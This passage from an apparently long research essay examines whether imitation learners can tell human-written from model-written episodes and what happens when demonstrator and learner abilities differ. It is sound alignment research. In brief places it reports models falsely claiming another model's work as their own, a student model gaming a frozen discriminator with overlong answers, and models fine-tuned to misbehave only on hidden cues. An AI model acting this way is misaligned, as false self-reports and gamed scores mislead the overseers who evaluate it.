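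| 17 | Applying conservation of mass to the whole experiment | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | Assigning oxidation states | 37% | 80% |

Two chemistry education experts examined the items and found that the chatbots avoided traps that teachers set for common misconceptions, such as the belief that table salt consists of atoms instead of ions. The chatbots did worse on questions that depended on a picture, subtle wording or a long calculation. These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew in advance which items favoured chatbots and which favoured students, and they did not examine the items on which both groups performed alike.

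The average of 76% also obscures how much higher the newer chatbots scored than the older ones. Zeinfeld and colleagues point out that this may be because the newer ones had seen the questions in training. A pattern of errors that helps identify Claude 3.5 may therefore be useless for identifying Claude 4.5, and both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### How the evidence adds up

Person-fit statistics need only a ranking of the items by difficulty. A distinguisher that uses the success rates of people and models on each item can do better by comparing how likely a person and a model would each be to give the whole set of answers.

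Suppose a test has 20 items. A person has a 0.9 chance of answering each of the first ten correctly and a 0.6 chance on each of the last ten, while a model has the reverse. Both average 15 correct answers, and their totals have the same distribution, so the total score gives no information about the author.

If the answers are independent, the probabilities multiply. A right answer on one of the first ten items is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely from a person as from the model, and a wrong one is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 times as likely. On the last ten items these ratios are turned upside down. Let A be the number right among the first ten and B the number right among the last ten. Then everything simplifies to

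$$\frac{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{person})}{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{model})} = 6^{A-B}$$

For a person, A averages 9 and B averages 6. The expected logarithm of the ratio is therefore 3 ln 6, or about 5.4 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), which corresponds to odds of roughly 215 to 1. For a model, the odds are the same in the other direction. Among the 100 pairs made up of one item from each half, a person also averages fewer Guttman errors than the model, 6 compared with 36.

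Individual papers vary around this average. Sometimes A equals B and the paper gives no evidence. If people and models are equally common, and the distinguisher guesses "person" whenever A is larger and guesses at random when A and B are equal, it is right about 95% of the time. To stop it, an editor would have to change some of the answers to bring A and B closer together.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. If the answers are independent, the success rates that Zeinfeld and colleagues published for their 22 chemistry items give an expected 5.7 nats of evidence for a chatbot's paper, or odds of about 300 to 1. The answers are not actually independent. An error in item 14, for instance, could carry over into item 15, so failing both is weaker evidence than two separate failures. Averaging six chatbots also ignores that a single chatbot tends to repeat its own mistakes.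 The true figure could be well below 5.7 nats, or higher for a distinguisher that knows the particular model's profile.

### Perfect papers and short episodes

A paper with every answer right has no Guttman errors, because it has no failed item to pair with a correct answer on a harder one. G and its maximum are both 0, so G* is undefined, and only the score can reveal that a model wrote the paper.

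The score alone may still be enough to identify the author. On the invented test, a person gets all 20 items right about once in 474 attempts, so a perfect score would be strong evidence against human authorship if the alternative were a model that never fails. But people differ in ability, and the best students get perfect scores far more often than this calculation predicts. If the human demonstrators are specialists who also rarely fail, neither the pattern nor the score helps identify the author. This situation is increasingly common, as the best models' near-perfect scores on Humanity's First Exam show.

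Short episodes also make the author harder to identify. Strugatski and Alexandron cite 20 items as the test length at which person-fit statistics can typically detect anomalies. With one item from each half of the invented test, the expected evidence falls to about 0.54 nats, or odds of 1.7 to 1, and the distinguisher is right 65% of the time. The total variation distance between the two kinds of author is 0.3 on two items and about 0.89 on twenty. An accuracy of 65% is too low to support accusing a student of cheating, but it matters for training by imitation, because a distance of 0.3 allows the learner to behave up to 30 percentage points worse in its own episodes than in human ones.

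A distinguisher also needs an estimate of how hard each item is for people. Strugatski and Alexandron had hundreds of students' answers to the same questions, but developers who record an engineer fixing a bug usually have one attempt at a task that nobody else has tried. They could estimate the difficulty from similar tasks, but the evidence would be weaker. Even a well-estimated misfit can have a cause other than model authorship, such as a learning disability, which Strugatski and Alexandron mention as a limitation.

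### What Wikipedia editors notice in free text

Free text has no answer key, so readers must decide what counts as an item. Wikipedia editors can tag a page they believe contains AI-generated text and may add a reason. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected all 11,882 such tags on the English Wikipedia from October 2024 to September 2026. Editors had given a reason for 6,046 of them, and the researchers sorted these reasons into 472 labels.

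Of these labels, 201 concern features of the text, such as typical vocabulary, dashes and formatting, and 148 concern content. The other labels refer to the author's behaviour, a general impression or an outside source. The content labels fall into four groups:

| Content cue | Labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for an encyclopedia | 62 | Stressing the subject's significance, speculation, vague attribution |
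| Inaccuracy | 46 | Invented references, incorrect facts, page categories that don't exist |
| Leftovers from a chatbot | 24 | Unfilled placeholders, remarks addressed to the user |
| Poor quality | 16 | Puffery, superficial analysis |

Only the 46 labels for inaccuracies resemble wrong answers on an exam, and most of them concern references, links or categories. Puffery could just as well count as style, and an editor can delete a placeholder without changing what can be learned from the text.

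The number of labels is a poor guide to how often editors use them. Among the 25 most common labels, those for textual features occur 2,876 times and those for content 1,939 times. Editors cite vocabulary typical of language models in 24% of the reasons and superficial analysis in 16%. No inaccuracy label is among the top 25, so none occurs in more than 1.4% of the reasons, although the 46 inaccuracy labels together must account for a larger share.

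These counts are a poor guide to which cues work. Morgenstern and colleagues did not check whether the editors were right, and three editors placed about 70% of the tags. Editors also learn from a shared Wikipedia page that lists signs of AI writing. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that cited a feature of the text fell from about 80% to under 20%. By the end, most reasons cited that page or a noticeboard instead.

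Morgenstern and colleagues also collected 74 survey responses, most of them from high-school students and undergraduates in Vermont. Some of the students thought errors were a sign of AI writing, and others thought the absence of errors was. Either group could be right about a particular model and task, but a reader cannot tell which without knowing how often people make the same errors. An editor can spot a suspicious dash at a glance but has to search for a reference to establish that it is invented. This extra work may be one reason inaccuracies appear so rarely in the tags.

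## Experiments on whether models notice who wrote an episode

In imitation learning, what matters is whether the model being trained can tell who wrote an episode, and it may respond to regularities that no reader has thought to list. Researchers have asked models whether they wrote a text, measured how their predictions change with the author, and looked for traces of the author in their internal activity. Some models notice text they didn't write, though they seldom mention it. They mostly use cues other than the patterns of right and wrong answers that reveal who wrote an exam paper.

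### Text inserted into a model's own turns

Some chat systems let a developer write the beginning of a model's reply, which the model then continues as if it had written it itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when they didn't write the beginning. They started with 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters. They asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept the question only if the model chose the same option every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model.

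They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or into the conversation as a complete earlier answer. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had written all the previous text attributed to it, and it had to reply "me" or "not me" immediately.

Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% when the inserted reasoning argued against its usual choice. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a model disowns inserted text and how often it accepts untouched text, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Opus 4.5 never disowned untouched text, so it must have noticed about 35% of the insertions. Letting it reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy in this condition to 96%. Four of the eight models tested almost never noticed an insertion.

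These figures measure recognition of an author only imperfectly, because in the standard version the model under test had written the inserted text itself, on instructions to argue for a given option. "Not me" was correct only because the model had not produced the text in that conversation. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had disowned inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mainly a visible opening marker that it rarely produces for casual questions.

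### Style, preference and success

Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument, to separate style from content. The table gives odds ratios for the four models that noticed insertions often enough to analyse. A ratio of 4.7 means the change multiplied the odds of the outcome by 4.7, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

| Model | "Not me", after rewording | "Not me", if the text opposes its usual choice | Return to usual choice, after rewording | Return to usual choice, if the text opposes it |
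|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 (not significant) | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

For the Claude models, a foreign style mainly affected whether they disowned the text, while a foreign preference mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer. Rewording did not change how often Gemini 3 Flash disowned the text, but it made the model somewhat less likely to go back to its usual answer. When the writer of the inserted text had five of Opus 4.5's ordinary answers whose style it could imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning and to zero in the other two positions.

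A model's return to its usual answer is weak evidence that it recognized someone else's text, because a model with a firm view may contradict a text no matter who wrote it. On questions about morality and seeking power, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer after 87% of the opposing insertions in its reasoning, compared with 49% on the harmless questions. Yet its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertions fell to 53%. It tended to treat the inserted view as its own mistake or to blame the question. Making the style uniform could therefore stop such a model from identifying the author, while its next step could still depend on what the author had said.

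Wang and colleagues ran a test that involved abilities rather than preferences, which makes it closer to the problem of competence profiles. They showed six models records of attempts to fix real software bugs and asked who had produced them. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a successful attempt as their own than a failed one. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

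Success indicates competence, but it is a misleading cue to authorship. A model that treats good work as its own will attribute a skilled engineer's episode to itself and its own failures to someone else. This bias depends only on whether the work succeeded, whereas person-fit statistics identify authors by which items they get right. The bias fits an older result from Davidson and colleagues, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), in which models asked to pick out their own answer picked the one they judged best.

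Verdicts also depend on a model's willingness to claim text. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the coding records, including most of those from its own successes. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most models rarely claim any text in a yes-or-no test, so their poor scores partly reflect reluctance. The wording of the question also affects the results. Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the coding records with one wording and 52% with another. Opus 4.5 also sometimes relied on hidden tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages, and removing them shifted its answers on one set of chats by 24 percentage points.

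### A foreign turn in a conversation

The coding records differed in length, tools and format as well as in author. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 2,772 items, built from 198 conversations. In most items, text from another source, usually a language model, replaced one of the assistant's turns. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely this turn was to have come from a different source than the assistant's other turns.

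Performance was measured by AUROC (the AUC used earlier), which here is the probability that a replaced turn gets a higher rating than an original one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.80, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored between 0.34 and 0.43, so they usually rated the original turns as more suspicious.

The ratings hardly depended on which model had written the replacement. This suggests that the models were detecting a mismatch with the surrounding turns rather than recognising particular authors. In one item, a formal list of resources written by GPT-4o-mini appeared among short, chatty replies about crime in Richmond, Virginia. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 85 and cited the change of style, while GPT-4o-mini rated it 10.

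Some of the conversations came from OASST1, a collection in which human volunteers played the assistant, so part of the task was to spot a machine's turn among a person's. Wang and colleagues do not report results for that part separately. Sensitivity to a mismatch would matter most in arrangements like Christiano's, where a person steps in for a single action, because an episode with one author throughout has no mismatch to detect.

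When the researchers asked models only to continue these conversations, each model mentioned tampering in under 1% of its replies. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't mention a stray paragraph about a software tool in the middle of a conversation about a Holocaust denier, although it had rated the same paragraph 100 when asked. A model's failure to mention authorship is therefore poor evidence that it noticed nothing.

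### How expected each word is

A learner could also respond to authorship without being able to report it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this in models' predictions. Before each token (a word or part of a word), a model assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum p \ln p$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. At even odds it is 0.69.

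Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 prompts, and G. and Lindsey ran every answer through every model. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. This effect was about zero in models near 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models near 70 billion. An extra 0.4 nats is like choosing among about 1.5 times as many equally likely tokens. The trend suggests that the effect may be larger in the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

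Models trained only to predict text from the web and similar sources did not show the effect. In OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with published intermediate versions, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. At that stage it occurred only for text in the assistant's turn, but later training extended it to other text. A model can therefore acquire this sensitivity by imitating replies it did not write.

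Part of the mechanism is surprise, S, which is −ln p for the token that actually came next. G. and Lindsey appended tokens of varying likelihood to a fixed text and measured how the entropy of the following prediction changed:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

When a model samples from its own probabilities, a token's surprise, S, equals the entropy, H, on average. The constant a is positive, so a token more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about the next one. In chats β is strongly negative, so the entropy drops even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Shifting the model's internal activity towards its representation of high surprise also raised the entropy, which is evidence that surprise is a cause of the change.

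A signal of this kind could survive the removal of every tell on an editor's list. If an author chooses tokens with probabilities q and a model predicts them with probabilities p, the average surprise per token is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

H(q) measures how unpredictable the author is. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the author and the model have the same probabilities for what they would write next. Any difference in those probabilities adds to it, including differences no one has named.

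In the treaty example, correcting 45 to 35 removes one very surprising token. It does not change which treaty the author mentioned first, or that the author thought a date needed no comment. If such small differences provide only 0.02 nats of evidence per token, they add up to 10 nats over 500 tokens, or odds of about 22,000 to 1, compared with the 5.7 nats estimated for a chatbot's chemistry paper. A distinguisher would need to know both authors' probabilities to extract all of this evidence, and no experiment has established how much of it a learner uses.

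### Human text or the model's own

Surprise alone can mislead, because very predictable human writing may be less surprising to a model than the model's own. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compared the BBC's own summaries of its news articles with one- or two-sentence summaries by four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had the article in its context, its average surprise distinguished its own summaries from the human ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. Without the article, the AUC was between 0.32 and 0.52. For Ministral-3-8B, which had the lowest AUC, the BBC summaries were usually less surprising than its own, possibly because the BBC summaries were in its training data.

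A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity scored at least 0.98 with or without the article, even for the smallest model. Information that separates human from model summaries is therefore present in models smaller than those in which G. and Lindsey found almost no effect on entropy. But Ardoin and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled examples, so its success does not show that the models use this information. All the human summaries also came from one broadcaster, and its house style may explain much of the score.

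In a separate test, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B directly whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. It claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and human-written ones with a probability near zero. It also denied writing Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, which it could predict almost word for word, so it was not simply claiming any text it found predictable. The test covered one model and about 30 summaries per condition.

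A model's explicit verdicts on authorship seem to have their own mechanism. G. and Lindsey asked the same Llama model whether someone had written the start of its answer for it. They could reverse its verdict by replacing its stored representation of the user's question with that of a related question. Applying only the part of this change in the model's representations of surprise and entropy had no effect, while applying the rest reproduced the full reversal. A model that wrongly claims to have written a text may therefore still predict the continuation differently than it would for its own text.

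### Models trained on mixed sources

These studies tested recognition, mostly whether a model could tell its own work from others' rather than human work from model work. None trained a model on human and model episodes of the same task and then compared how it behaved after human steps with how it behaved after its own. Such an experiment would test the argument for concealment directly. Repeating it with the style made uniform, and then with the errors matched as well, would show which cues the model relies on.

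Some of the nearest evidence comes from chess, where a list of moves has no prose style that could identify the player. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that a small language model trained on 16 million human games, without the players' ratings, learned to estimate skill from the moves alone. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

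That estimate also affected how well it played. Against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, the model won 69.6% of its games from the normal starting position but only 16.7% after 20 random opening moves. Karvonen then added a "high skill" signal to the model's internal activity, which raised its win rate after random openings to 43.2% but its win rate from the normal start only to 72.3%. The model probably took the random moves as a sign of weak players and played at that level. Random moves also lead to unfamiliar and sometimes losing positions, which could account for the rest of the drop. All the authors here were human, but the skill shown in earlier moves changed the skill of later ones, as the argument for concealment predicts.

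Maia-2, a chess model that does receive the players' ratings, also plays differently depending on whom it is imitating. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) selected positions in which the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Retraining only the output layer raised its accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%, which shows that the rest of the network still held much of the information needed to find the best move when imitating weak players.

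Language models can also learn separate behaviours from mixed data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on a mix of harmless data and harmful data, such as insecure code. The models behaved well in ordinary tests but badly when the prompt contained cues from the harmful data. Those cues were probably much easier to notice than an author's pattern of errors, and the two kinds of data differed in the behaviour they trained as well as in source.

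What a model learns from continuing text it did not write can carry over to text it starts itself. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes this happening in reinforcement learning on hard problems, where attempts began with text the current model had not produced. The learning carried over as long as the beginning and the continuation were sufficiently related. In reinforcement learning, however, a good solution earns the same reward whoever wrote the beginning. Training a model to imitate a mixture of authors rewards a different continuation for each author, so less may carry over.

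## Theory: imitating someone whose abilities differ from one's own

When a learner cannot do what its demonstrator did, what it does instead depends on how its training measures closeness to the demonstrator. Several standard measures favour copying the demonstrator's failures.

### A robot that can copy only the failures

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials, the person stacks them in about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but only by working slowly, which takes 10 seconds. It can imitate the person's failures almost exactly.

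Christiano argues that for many natural meanings of "best", the best imitation is for the robot to fail every time. This gives it the highest chance of doing the same thing as the person, the smallest KL divergence, and the best chance of passing for the person. To check the claim, treat fast stacking, slow stacking and failure as three separate outcomes and compare three robots:

| Measure | Always fails | Fails 5%, stacks slowly 95% | Always stacks slowly |
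|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the person in a given trial | 5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| KL(robot ‖ person) | 3.0 nats | infinite | infinite |
| KL(person ‖ robot) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.59 nats | 0.66 nats | 0.69 nats |

KL(robot ‖ person) averages over what the robot does. It is ln 20, or about 3 nats, for a robot that always fails, because the person fails one time in 20. It is infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. KL(person ‖ robot) averages over what the person does, and it is infinite for all three robots because none of them ever stacks quickly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both the robot and the person with an equal mixture of the two. Adversarial training, in which a learner competes against a distinguisher, minimises this divergence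 if the distinguisher is ideal.

Christiano's claim is mostly right. Always failing ranks first on every measure except total variation distance, where it ties with the robot that fails 5% of the time. Always stacking slowly ranks last or ties for last on every measure, although it is what the person wants. Christiano concludes that users shouldn't even want a guarantee that the imitator never does anything they wouldn't do, because such a guarantee would rule out slow stacking.

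### What ordinary training would do

Ordinary imitation training raises the probability a model gives to the demonstrator's actions, which amounts to minimising KL(person ‖ robot). A real model keeps this divergence finite by giving every action a little probability, and its behaviour then depends on where that probability comes from.

Suppose the robot fails with probability q and otherwise stacks slowly. Let g be the small probability, according to the model, that an attempt at slow stacking takes only 3 seconds. Let ε be a small background probability that the model gives to a fast stack whatever the robot attempts. The best fit to the person's trials is approximately the q that maximises

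$$0.95\,\ln\big[(1-q)\,g+\varepsilon\big]+0.05\,\ln q$$

and the solution is q = 0.05(1 + ε/g), up to a maximum of 1. If ε is tiny compared with g, the robot fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, which is close to what the person wants. If ε is at least 19 times g, it fails every time. The result therefore depends on whether the model treats a 10-second stack as a near miss for a 3-second one, a detail that its designers may never have considered.

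*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between training methods in a toy experiment. The teacher produced numbers from 0 to 9 from a distribution with several peaks, while the student could produce only a single bell curve. Ordinary training on the teacher's outputs spread the student's probability over all the numbers, while adversarial training concentrated it on a part of the distribution that the student could match. In the block-stacking example, the only part the robot can match is failure.

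Michael Cohen, who along with Marcus Hutter argues that imitation is safe, has replied to Christiano that good sequence prediction is enough. He says a learner that approximates ideal Bayesian prediction will pick up every human ability it is able to learn. It might fail as the robot does if it has too few examples or approximates badly. Cohen thinks that asking it to go further and simply solve the task amounts to wishing for a safe general AI.

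The calculation above partly supports Cohen, since a model with a sensible idea of near misses does stack the blocks. His reply helps less when the learner lacks knowledge. A language model can type any sentence a person can, so its limits lie mostly in what it knows. Suppose it learns from someone who remembers the title of the book about the two treaties. If the model has never seen that title, it can still learn that a title comes next, and it predicts best by spreading its guesses over plausible titles. When it then writes an answer, it invents a title, so imitating better-informed people could teach it overconfidence.

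### Meeting halfway

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game in which the demonstrator adapts to the learner. In every round of the basic game, a human, Hugh, and the AI system in training, Arthur, both attempt a task, such as writing an explanation of a given quality and clarity. The evaluator, Eva, then guesses which attempt is whose. Hugh must always succeed at the task while trying to pass for Arthur. Arthur has no information about what counts as success and scores only by passing for Hugh. The game with rare human checks described earlier is the version for everyday use.

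The players adjust over many rounds until one of them is stuck. If Eva is stuck because it cannot distinguish Hugh from Arthur, the training has worked. Hugh always succeeds at the task, and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so Arthur must be succeeding too. The game can also end with Hugh unable to do the task in a way that looks like Arthur's work, or with Arthur unable to produce anything that looks like Hugh's.

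The assumption about Eva is hard to meet when work is hard to judge. If Eva cannot recognise a flawed proof, Arthur can pass for Hugh even when his own proofs are flawed.

Christiano describes what the game can teach as the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. Suppose Eva learns to sort all the successful ways of doing a task into two groups, H and A. If Hugh cannot learn to succeed by any method in A, and Arthur cannot learn to succeed by any method in H, Eva can always tell Hugh and Arthur apart and the training fails. The intersection can do the task if Eva cannot learn any such sorting.

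The intersection can allow very little. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Eva can put walking in H and crawling in A. The intersection then allows no movement, although both players can move.

Block stacking turns out better. Eva could put 3-second stacks in H and 10-second stacks in A, but Hugh can slow down so that Arthur can match him. Eva might next notice how smoothly the arm moves, and Hugh would have to disguise that as well. He needs to know what Eva is responding to, so Christiano suggests giving him detailed feedback or a model he can inspect, or training Eva to explain its judgements.

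Chi and colleagues' main experiment ran the game with a demonstrator that did not adapt. GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model, took Hugh's role as the teacher, and smaller open models took Arthur's role as the student. The distinguisher started as a copy of the student and learned to score the teacher's answers higher than the student's, while the student learned to raise its own score. On a test set of chat prompts, this training raised the grade of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for ordinary training on the teacher's answers.

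GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7 on that test. The student is unlikely to have really overtaken its teacher. The grader was another language model judging ordinary chat answers, so the test probably did not measure the abilities in which the two models differ most. The experiment is better evidence that the game can run on language models than that the game closes a gap in ability.

It also supports two of Christiano's practical points. He warned that Arthur and Eva need roughly equal strength. When Chi and colleagues skipped the initial training that brought a 7-billion-parameter student closer to the teacher, the student's grade fell from 50.8 to 49.7. They attributed this to a distinguisher that could win too easily. Christiano also expected Eva to need continued training. When the distinguisher was frozen, the student began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps, which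 raised its score without making it more like the teacher.

Training Eva only against Arthur's latest strategy is risky too, because the two could cycle through the same strategies. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano suggests training Eva against every strategy Arthur has used so far. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar method for language models, which keeps the student's old answers for training the distinguisher but trains the student only on new ones.

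### What the demonstrator gives up

In this game the human does the masking, by giving up methods that the machine lacks. In the video game with the star that only the human can collect, suppose the coins are worth 100 points and the star another 50. The human can then score 150 and the learner 100, so a human who skips the star gives up 50 points.

While Eva uses the star to tell the human from the learner, a learner trained to satisfy Eva may spend the game chasing it and finish with, say, 20 points. Once the human leaves the star alone, Eva learns a new rule, the human avoids whatever that rule detects, and the process repeats. If the star was the only important difference, both players end up with 100 points, which is 80 more than the learner had before and 50 fewer than the human had.

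This learner could not have used the lost part of the lesson, but a more capable successor could. A successor trained on the masked records would learn to walk past stars, and might even conclude that players should avoid them. Similarly, an engineer who would normally phone a colleague to settle a question has to settle it some other way, because the model cannot make calls. The record then no longer shows that phoning was the sensible thing to do.

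In the invented 20-item test from earlier, the person has a 0.9 chance of success on items where the model has only a 0.6 chance, and the chances are swapped on the other items. Authors can miss an item deliberately, but they cannot raise their own success rate at will. The best pattern that both can produce is therefore 0.6 on every item, which lowers the average score from 15 to 12. If the task is to answer correctly, Hugh's rule of always succeeding would forbid such deliberate errors, and a learner that copied them would learn wrong answers.

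Any method of masking has a drawback of this kind, and its minimum size depends on how much the two authors' episodes differ initially. Training by meeting halfway also discourages abilities that only the machine has, because Eva identifies Arthur when it solves a problem in a way that Hugh never could.

Cohen thinks the scheme does no better than plain imitation, and perhaps combines the drawbacks of the approaches it was supposed to improve on. Cohen is right that Hugh's efforts add nothing if Arthur predicts well enough to stack the blocks slowly without help. But if Arthur would otherwise always fail, a slow human demonstration gives him a success to copy. Christiano defends the scheme by arguing that Arthur cannot do a task outside the intersection in a human-like way at all, so no scheme for human-like behaviour could teach it.

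### Demonstrators with AI assistants

Hugh would have to give up less if a machine helped him. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggests that one AI system could carry out basic motions under a person's direction, and that records of this could train another system to combine such motions into complex tasks. In the video game, the person might control an AI avatar with instructions such as "move to point X". The avatar's path would then look like a machine's even though a person chose the destination.

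An assistant that resembles the learner hides how a human moves, but not which destination or problem the person chose. If a distinguisher can identify people by those choices, the assistant would have to influence the choices too, and the episode would contain less human judgement.

Christiano also mentions searching automatically for a path that is close to the human's but that Eva judges to be a machine's. This lets the person play normally, but it changes the record afterward, so the demonstration may show a path that nobody has tried.

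Assistants can also improve the demonstrations, and Christiano expects people working with them to be able to far exceed what people can do alone. Systems trained on records of this joint work could then assist the next demonstrators. He is unsure how often this would work. The safety argument also changes, because the learner now imitates the person and the assistant together, including any bad habits of the assistant that the person fails to notice.

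Some meeting halfway already happens without anyone planning it. Christiano points out that researchers tend to choose tasks that current systems can do, and to demonstrate them by methods those systems can copy.

### Scoring only what matters

In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) proposed changing how the imitation is scored instead of changing what the demonstrator does. If users care about some aspects of human behaviour more than others, training can emphasise those aspects. For example, if the score for block stacking depends only on whether the tower stands, a robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time perfectly matches a person with the same success rate.

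One of Taylor's methods is moment matching, which copies summary statistics such as the mean and variance. In her example, a person answers a question with a number, and the imitator draws its answer from a bell curve fitted to such answers. This can go wrong if the real answers do not form a bell curve. If people answer 10 three quarters of the time and 50 otherwise, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is about 17. A bell curve with these values gives a negative number about one time in eight, although no person ever gives one.

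Another method estimates what the person seems to be aiming for, models the person as pursuing that aim imperfectly, then runs that model. Taylor also suggests adding scores together, such as one for the probability given to the person's exact actions and another for how well the summary statistics match. She is unsure whether any of this is safe. The system might be doing something dangerous wherever it does a task differently from a human, and a selective score is designed to permit such differences.

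Selective scoring helps a learner that cannot match its demonstrator, but it also leaves evidence of who the demonstrator was. A learner that is not scored on timing can still see from the record that the first block took half a second to place, and can infer that a person placed it.

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, raised a related worry in reply to Cohen. A system that imitates people has to put effort into predicting slips, biases and chance associations that have nothing to do with the task, whereas a system that pursues a goal can model people only as closely as the goal requires. Dangerous goal-seeking systems might therefore become possible before imitators that are both safe and capable.

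Cohen replied that an imitator with limited accuracy would mostly get the irrelevant quirks wrong, because the task and the usual human approach to it explain most of what a person does. He accepted that there was probably some effect of the kind Wei Dai described, but thought it was small. If Cohen is right, leaving out the quirks does little harm to the imitator's work, but the absence of human slips still makes the imitator distinguishable from a person. Correcting the slips in the demonstrations would remove that difference, and the learner would not have to predict them.

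### Finding another way, or stopping

Roboticists face the same problem whenever a person demonstrates a task to a robot with a different body. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that cannot jump high enough to dunk a basketball and would do better to learn a layup. Misspecification error is the paper's term for the part of the loss that no amount of data or computation can remove.

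One of the algorithms from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues looks for the policy whose behaviour is closest to the expert's. Its guarantee limits the shortfall to three times the remaining distance, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. For the three outcomes of block stacking, the distance is 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the limit is larger than the worst possible loss. They also show that no algorithm can be efficient in every case of this kind, because without further assumptions the number of queries it needs can double with each extra step in the task.

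Their practical answer is to let the learner practise from states it can reach. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. Among the methods that let the learner practise, only the one that started it from reachable states solved the maze. Behavioural cloning did poorly throughout their tests. However, the reachable states in these experiments came from the best policy available to the learner, and developers would not normally have that policy.

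This method uses the expert's records to define what the learner should aim for, and records from a machine with the learner's own body to show where to practise. The expert doesn't have to give up any methods, but the learner must be able to practise and get feedback, which plain imitation from a fixed set of episodes does not allow.

A learner could also stop when it can no longer predict what the expert would do. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) compare the learner's policy with a small set of alternatives that also fit the expert's recorded actions, and the learner stops at the first disagreement. It should rarely stop in conditions like those of its training, and elsewhere it should do about as well as the expert until it stops. If none of the available policies can reproduce the expert, the guarantee weakens gradually as the mismatch grows.

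A model that has never seen the book title would do much better to stop than to invent one, and different policies that fit the same records could well disagree about what the title is. But if human demonstrators would have continued at that point, stopping is also a sign that a model wrote the text.

### Indistinguishability as a ground for safety

Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be easy to distinguish from any person, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. This last claim is doubtful when the imitator's abilities differ from those of the people it imitates.

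Suppose first that the learner is less able than the human. A limit based on total variation distance, like the one given earlier, is too weak to be useful at a distance of 0.95. The robot that always fails is useless for stacking, but it has a much stronger guarantee, because it only does what the person does in 5% of trials. No event can be more than 20 times as likely with this robot as with the person, so a one-in-a-million accident becomes at most a one-in-50,000 accident. The slow stacker is more useful but has no such limit, because the person never showed what can happen during a 10-second stack.

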